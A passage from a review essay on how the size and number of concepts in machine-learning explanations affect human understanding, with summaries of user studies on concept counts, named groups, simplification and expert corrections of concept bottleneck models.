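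If this carries over to explanations, the best granularity depends on the reader. A teacher may easily distinguish a student who keeps pausing lectures from one who keeps rewinding them, while a parent may only need to know that their child finds the lectures hard to follow. None of these experiments involved explanations of a model, though, so their results only suggest hypotheses about how large a concept should be.

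### Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts

The proposed limit of 32 concepts per explanation comes from an experiment that Ramaswamy and colleagues ran with 125 people recruited online. Each participant looked at ten images. Three groups marked which concepts were present in each image, using a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes, such as a bedroom, and they then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example images of each scene instead of concepts.

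| Explanation | Median time per image, seconds | Concepts recognised, percent | Model's prediction identified, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example images | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

The share of the listed concepts in an image that participants marked as present ("concepts recognised") fell as the lists got longer. Participants also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so they may have checked the longer lists more hastily. The extra concepts may also have been harder to spot, in which case the number of concepts was not the only cause of the drop.

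For the three lists, the last column is based on the scene that scored highest given the concepts each participant had marked, not on the participant's own guess. The researchers chose images for which perfect marking would always give the model's prediction, so every error came from a mistake in recognising concepts. Accuracy stayed almost the same from 8 to 32 concepts even though recognition got worse, perhaps because the additional concepts had little weight. The advantage over example images was 3 to 5 points, which is small given standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

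The limit of 32 is therefore based mainly on recognition and on people's stated preferences. In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, using a chart that showed how often each explanation agreed with the model. Of these, 28 percent chose 8 concepts, 33 percent chose 16, 21 percent chose 32 and only 6 percent chose 64, which leaves about 12 percent for 4. Nearly three quarters preferred 16 or fewer, so 32 looks more like the most people will tolerate than a number to aim for.

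These preferences also depended on how much accuracy the extra concepts added. One participant chose 32 concepts because that explanation was the most correct, while another chose 16 because longer lists were only slightly better. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations.

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents a method that lets the user set the number of concepts in an explanation. Its main experiments use 16. The user can also choose to express concepts as present or absent rather than as numbers, because "there is a bed" is easier to reason with than a 0.74 probability of a bed. However, the simpler form can make the explanation less faithful to the model. For a model that distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes,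 the average gap between the explanation's output and the model's was 0.93 when concepts could take any numerical value and 4.20 when they could only be present or absent. Both explanations had 16 concepts, so the number of concepts alone does not determine how easy an explanation is to read or how faithful it is.

### Concepts available and concepts shown

A model can have a large vocabulary of concepts and use only a few of them in each explanation, and the two numbers are easily confused. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists two ways to measure the size of a concept-based explanation: counting the concepts whose relevance exceeds a threshold, or counting all the concepts tested. If a method tests a thousand concepts and finds ten relevant, the first count is ten and the second is a thousand.

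Neither count measures how much each concept covers. By either count, a list of seven single features is more complex than GPT-4's six groups of student data, although a teacher might find the list much easier to check.

A larger vocabulary can even help when the explanation stays short. *ConSim* (2025) tested how well a reader can predict a model's output from an explanation, using language models as the readers. The number of concepts extracted from the model ranged from 3 to 500, and the best number was often very high. The paper attributes this to showing readers only the most important concepts. A large vocabulary can offer a more precise concept for each case without making the explanation longer. But language models can read long lists without tiring, so the experiment can't show how many concepts a person could follow.

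According to Panousis and Marcos, the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues encouraged researchers to build models that use only a few concepts per image, often from a vocabulary of thousands. They measure sparsity as the share of concepts that are inactive. This measure is useful for comparing models with the same vocabulary, but it can mislead a designer who wants a short explanation. If 99 percent of 5,000 concepts are inactive, 50 are active. A model with 112 concepts would have only about 11 active at 90 percent sparsity, so the less sparse model would give the shorter explanation.

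Someone who studies a model's behaviour across many images also has to consider the number of explanations. The method in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* can find thousands of explanations for one image, but ten or fewer were enough to cover all the images in most of the behaviours examined. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones did, as one would expect, since a long combination of concepts is less likely to recur. This is a good reason to look for short explanations first.

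### Naming a new group

A name may make a group easier to use, but learning what the name means takes effort. Lage and colleagues tested this with rules about fictional aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The rules described either which foods an alien liked in different situations or which medicines suited its symptoms. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the answer.

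The researchers ran six experiments, three with each version. They varied the length of the rules, the groups of conditions, and how often a condition was repeated. They recruited 900 people but analysed the results of only 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could do the task fairly well. Only two of the experiments, with 117 participants, varied the groups of conditions.

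In those two experiments, a group was a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules, such as "sleepy or coughing". Each set of rules had one, three or five groups. In half of the questions, the rules repeated the full phrase each time. In the other half, a separate line gave the group a name, and the rules used only that name. Participants had to work out every group to find the answer.

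The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly, in seconds.

| Change | Clinical version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more group | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Groups left unnamed instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

The labels of the two versions may be swapped, because the paper's text repeatedly gives results for one version that its tables give for the other. This makes little difference here, since the effects go in the same direction in both.

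Going from one group to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added only 8 or 9. Repeating a condition had no statistically significant effect. The estimate of 6 seconds per group combines named and unnamed groups, so it doesn't show whether an extra group adds more time when it has a name.

People were faster with fewer, longer lines than with named groups. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time because they shorten the rules and divide the reasoning into smaller steps, which is consistent with chunking. They suggest that named groups could be slower because the reader has to look at two lines instead of one, or because the definitions made the rules harder to scan.

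The extra lines alone probably don't explain the difference, because the named versions had three more lines on average, which would add only about 3 seconds at the rate for ordinary rules. A definition takes more work than an ordinary rule because the reader has to find it, decide whether it applies and remember the result while returning to the rule that uses it. Readers can skip most ordinary rules as soon as they see that the rules are irrelevant.

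Neither the number of groups nor naming them significantly changed accuracy. Participants had been told to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would mostly have slowed them down. Accuracy was slightly lower with unnamed groups in both versions, and a larger experiment might show that names prevent some errors. Participants rated the task about 0.2 points harder on a five-point scale for each additional group. The researchers warn that these ratings may partly reflect pay, because online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

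The result does not settle whether named groups help an expert who already knows them, such as a teacher who has talked about "regularity" for years and does not need to look it up. Each question was about a different alien, to discourage people from carrying over what they had learned, so the names could not become familiar chunks. Lage and colleagues say the effect of familiarity needs further study, and they cite earlier research in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work out a program's answer faster.

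The experiment is more relevant to groups that a reader has never seen before, such as clusters found by an algorithm or latents labelled by a language model. The reader has to learn what each group's name covers. This effort may be worthwhile for a teacher who reads the same six names every week, but less so for someone who receives a single explanation of a rejected loan.

### Merging details and removing them

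A more recent experiment comes closer to separating the size of concepts from their number. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) asked 99 people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti according to invented rules. For example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it grows in water or mud.

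The researchers simplified the explanations in two ways:

- Merging replaces details that lead to the same conclusion with a single broader one. "Grows in water" becomes "grows in water or mud".
- Removal leaves out details that are the same in every case. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, the explanation does not mention them.

The rules could be simplified only if they still gave the same answer for every specimen in the experiment. Merging makes a detail coarser but generally doesn't change the number of entries in the explanation, while removing a detail shortens the explanation and leaves the other details unchanged.

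Participants saw two examples of each kind of plant or mushroom with explanations, then classified six new ones without explanations. One group had the full explanations, and the other three had explanations with merged details, removed details, or both. People who saw merged details made fewer errors than those who saw the full explanations, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. Removing details alone did not significantly improve accuracy.

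The group whose explanations had both changes was the fastest, and was significantly faster than the groups with full explanations or merged details only. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that merging helps people understand and removal saves effort. The claim about removal is less certain, because removal alone did not significantly change how long people took. But that group had only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049).

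Another possible reason accuracy improved is that the coarser explanations gave people more information, not that coarser details are easier to follow. Someone who reads that a flower needs water because it grows in water can't tell that mud would also count. "Water or mud" reveals more of the rule. Merging features in a model's explanation would not necessarily add information. A teacher who reads "video activity" instead of "pauses" and "rewinds" learns less about the student.

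Neither change significantly affected how confident people felt or how useful they found the explanations. People may not notice when one level of detail helps them more than another, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask for ratings, such as the one in which people preferred Xie and colleagues' two-level explanations.

Other crowdsourced experiments found that people estimated a classification model's predictions better when the explanations struck a balance between coarse and fine concepts. This fits the idea that both extremes are hard to use, but the best size may differ between datasets, since a concept that is coarse for one task may be fine for another.

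### Making a concept familiar

Designers can also make a concept easier to understand without changing how much it covers. He, Balayn and colleagues (2022), in *It Is like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!*, tried explaining concepts through analogies with everyday knowledge. People found some analogies more helpful than others, depending on the analogies' qualities. Their understanding also varied with their own experience, so an analogy that helps one reader may mean little to another. Analogies can also make an explanation longer without adding concepts.

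For small groups, listing the features may be simpler than inventing a name. In Saribatur and colleagues' experiment, people read merged details as "water or mud" rather than under a name such as "wet habitat", and this was enough to improve their accuracy. In the alien experiments, too, people were faster when the conditions appeared in full. An explanation for a teacher could similarly use "pauses and rewinds" instead of a new term such as "playback control". Listing features works for two or three, but not for a group as large as "Interaction Patterns".

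## Whether granularity changes what experts do

The ideal test of granularity would show people explanations of the same prediction at different levels of detail, then compare which help they offer, whether they catch a wrong prediction, and whether their corrections improve the model. Researchers have mostly studied these outcomes separately, and several studies changed something besides granularity.

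### Choosing how to help a student

The survey of 56 teachers compared single features with expert groups. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, describes the procedure. The teachers imagined being teaching assistants on the digital signal processing course, which 23.1 percent of students passed. They saw predictions for four students based on the first four weeks, and rated explanations from four models from 1 to 5.

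Feature Gating listed individual features, and Group Routing used the learning patterns, such as "proactivity". The other two models used all 45 features from each of the four weeks, for a total of 180 values. A neural additive model (NAM) scored each value separately, and a self-explaining neural network (SENN) formed five unnamed concepts automatically.

| Criterion | Single features | Expert groups | NAM | SENN |
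|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.25 | 3.30 |
| Helps to judge whether to trust the model | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.28 | 3.64 |
| Helps to know what feedback to give (actionability) | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.08 | 3.25 |
| Complete | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.18 | 3.76 |
| Concise | 3.68 | 3.72 | 3.13 | 2.82 |
| Average, weighted by importance to teachers | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.20 | 3.38 |

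The conference version by Swamy and colleagues has the same scores. Its text reports that single features did significantly better than NAM and SENN on everything except completeness. This is surprising for trust, where single features led SENN by only 0.14 points.

The evidence that single features beat expert groups is weaker. According to the earlier version, single features' 0.35-point lead in usefulness was not statistically significant. Neither version gives a significance result for their 0.40-point lead in actionability, but the ratings varied about as much on both criteria, so this lead could also be due to chance. The groups' 0.04-point lead in conciseness is negligible.

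Feature groups scored lowest on completeness, even though each one covers several features. This may be because each group's chart combined its features into one score.

The two models could also select different behaviours. In the published examples, one selected work on quizzes and problems, and the other selected "proactivity". Teachers who preferred the first explanation may simply have found quizzes easier to give feedback on.

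The study measured only the teachers' opinions. None of them wrote feedback to a student, and they did not know whether the predictions were right. They taught at every level from primary to graduate school, whereas the course was for master's students. Swamy and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that general conclusions would require many more tasks and kinds of expertise.

A more direct test would show some teachers a group and others its members, using the same model for both, and compare the advice they write. If the group follows the same-action rule, both sets of teachers should write similar advice. If their advice differs, the group is probably too coarse.

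### Catching a wrong prediction

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments to measure what people did with a model's predictions. The 3,800 participants, all laypeople, estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model used either all eight facts or only floor area and number of bathrooms, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The researchers built the two models to make the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

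In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part. Those who had a model went through three steps for each apartment:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, with average errors $129,000 apart. But understanding the model much better hardly changed people's decisions. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the visible two-feature model significantly more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. The errors in their own estimates differed by at most about $16,000 between versions, or roughly 1 percent of the average price.

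The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, the model predicted an unrealistic $1.5 million. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. Those who could see the two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. The number of features did not seem to strongly affect whether people caught the mistake.

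The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the US median, and the main results were the same.

The third used another measure of how far people follow a model, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

For example, someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. Again, people did not follow the visible two-feature model significantly more than the hidden eight-feature one. This time, a visible formula did not make mistakes harder to catch, possibly because participants had estimated every price before they saw the model and so had already paid attention to each apartment.

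The fourth experiment tested this idea with the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A visible formula again made people less likely to correct the model's mistake, but only when there was no warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself.

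These results weaken the argument that short lists of single features improve people's decisions by helping them understand a model. Longer lists may still do harm, though. In unplanned analyses, people who saw the eight-feature formula made slightly less accurate estimates than everyone else and followed the model least on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped.

The longer formula's content may have contributed to this. Its weight for total rooms was negative because that feature overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. A reader could easily mistake the negative weight for an error. Grouping the three features as "rooms" would have avoided this confusion, but it would also have hidden the large weight on bathrooms that caused the model's mistake.

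In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) found no evidence that the number of features mattered in a different task. They showed 796 people charts of the most important features in two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Each chart had between 1 and 19 features. However, people chose correctly 54.8 percent of the time when the importance scores were random, and 50.9 to 61.6 percent of the time with real explanations. If the charts helped so little at any length, the experiment could hardly show which length was best.

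### Noticing that a concept is too specific

A model can also make a correct prediction for a bad reason, such as recognising danger on a railway from the scenery. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people notice this. They told 59 people that an AI had classified pictures of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. The AI was simulated, and it explained each decision with five other pictures that it supposedly treated as similar.

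If the five pictures show people at different places along the line but always close to the tracks, the concept is roughly "person close to the tracks". If they also all have the same background, the concept is narrower, and the AI may fail to recognise danger elsewhere. The best explanation would therefore use pictures that share the relevant features but have different backgrounds.

Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. The table shows their average ratings when a feature matched the original picture in all five examples and when it matched in only two or three.

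| Feature | Same in all pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People preferred explanations that kept the three relevant features the same, but they did not rate the AI lower for keeping the background the same, and the small difference was not statistically significant. In some cases they preferred the same background, especially when the distance varied. Of the 59 participants, 14 rated the same background at least 5 points higher than varied backgrounds, while only 5 rated varied backgrounds higher by that much.

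An instruction video had warned participants that pictures could be too similar, and that the AI might then fail on new images. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged whether the background matters for danger, an easier question than whether the AI relied on it.

They also describe an earlier study by Müller in which the concept was broader than the original picture. The picture showed someone walking on the tracks, and the explanation showed people doing various things on the tracks. Participants rated this explanation as low as one in which everyone was doing the wrong thing. The participants seem to have taken the more general concept for a mistake.

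If experts react the same way, their approval is a poor guide to how specific a concept should be. But the participants were novices, and a railway safety specialist might recognise the problem more easily. On the other hand, the study made the problem unusually easy to spot by repeating exactly the same background. In practice, the pictures might share only sunny weather or a rural setting.

### Correcting several concepts with one answer

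Granularity more directly affects how experts correct a concept bottleneck model. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) distinguishes individual interventions, in which an expert corrects one concept at a time, from group interventions, in which the expert corrects several related concepts together.

Correcting concepts in groups saves experts the most work when only one concept in each group can be true. If a model of fashion items has separate concepts for summer, winter and mild seasons, an expert who chooses "summer" automatically switches off the other two. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), about 20 group corrections on bird images improved accuracy almost as much as 90 individual ones.

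This does not necessarily make the work 4.5 times faster. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the total cost for one way of choosing which concepts to correct as roughly

τ_g + 3τ_f + nτ_i

Here τ_g is the time it takes to predict the concepts, τ_f is the time it takes to predict the outcome from them, and τ_i is the time an expert takes to check and correct one of n concepts. The expert's time is usually the largest part, since a computer makes the predictions quickly. If correcting one concept takes 5 seconds, correcting 90 takes seven and a half minutes. Correcting 20 groups takes less than two minutes at 5 seconds each, but five minutes at 15 seconds each. Groups stop saving time once a group correction takes 4.5 times as long as an individual one.

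A question about a group of concepts could take longer to answer because the expert has to compare several options. The response times in Lage and colleagues' study suggest that unfamiliar groups would slow people down further. If several concepts in a group can be true at once, the expert has to check each one.

Grouping concepts can also change what an expert is asked first. The method in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* scores each concept by how useful correcting it would be, then ranks groups by their average score. Suppose one group has scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has scores of 0.4 and 0.4. The second group ranks higher, with an average of 0.4 compared with 0.3, even though the first group contains the most useful single correction.

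An expert who answers wrongly can introduce more errors when correcting a group of concepts than when correcting a single one. If the model correctly recognises a winter coat but the expert chooses "summer", both "summer" and "winter" become wrong. When the concepts in a group exclude one another, a wrong choice makes at most two of them wrong, however large the group is. It can make more of them wrong when they do not exclude one another, as with the vegetables in Hill and colleagues' HiCEM.

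Correcting a model's concepts does not always improve its predictions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, one version learned to predict concepts and outcomes together, and replacing its predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. The model's internal version of each concept did not quite match the human one. A version that learned the two steps independently did best when all ten knee concepts were corrected, but slightly worse than the others without corrections. Designers who expect experts to correct many concepts at once may therefore want to train the two steps independently.

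### When people make the corrections

Researchers often calculate the benefit of correcting concepts as if every correction were right, but people miss errors and change values that were already correct. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied this with 705 laypeople in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Some participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Others distinguished two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each model used six concepts and gave the right answer for 80 percent of the items shown.

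| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy, percent | Birds: people's accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Prediction only | 81 | 79 |
| Prediction and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Prediction and concepts that people could correct | 83 | 83 |

Overall, neither seeing the concepts nor being able to correct them led to significantly higher accuracy than seeing the prediction alone. But about a third of the people who could make corrections never did. When these people were excluded, the group's accuracy on birds rose to 86 percent, significantly higher than with the prediction alone. Excluding them made no difference for emails. People who make corrections may also be more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because it appeared only for birds.

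The difference between the tasks may come from how well people corrected the concepts. For emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong values and 9 percent of the right ones. For birds, they changed 33 percent of the wrong values and 5 percent of the right ones.

If 80 of every 100 concept values were right to begin with, people would fix about 4 wrong values and spoil about 7 right ones for emails, but fix about 7 and spoil 4 for birds. People probably changed some correct values to see how the model would react, so these figures may exaggerate the harm. They still show why a concept should be easy to judge, since deciding whether an email has an "operational tone" is more subjective than deciding whether a bird has a striped chest.

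### Corrections by dermatology professionals

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested corrections with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model gave a second opinion based on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about 70 percent of the images.

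Seven of the professionals together made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The changes generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. The people who made changes were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who made none. The study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

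Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the professionals gave different weight to the concepts. Correcting coarser concepts might have had more effect, since each correction would change more of the model's evidence. But it would not help if the model gave little weight to the whole group of signs, and a dermatologist may not be able to judge several signs with a single answer.

The changes may still have affected how much people trusted the model. When the professionals left the concepts alone, they agreed with its diagnosis 81.8 percent of the time, which is more often than the model was right. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6 percent of the time. But people are probably more likely to change concepts when they already doubt the diagnosis, so the changes may not have caused the disagreement.

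Every professional saw the same 22 concepts, so the study did not compare coarse concepts with fine ones. It did vary another kind of detail by showing half of the professionals maps of where in the image the model had found each concept. Those who saw the maps made 11 changes, compared with 82 by the others, but were right more often (81.7 percent compared with 75.0). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but it suggests that more detail could help experts make their own diagnosis even if they correct the model less.
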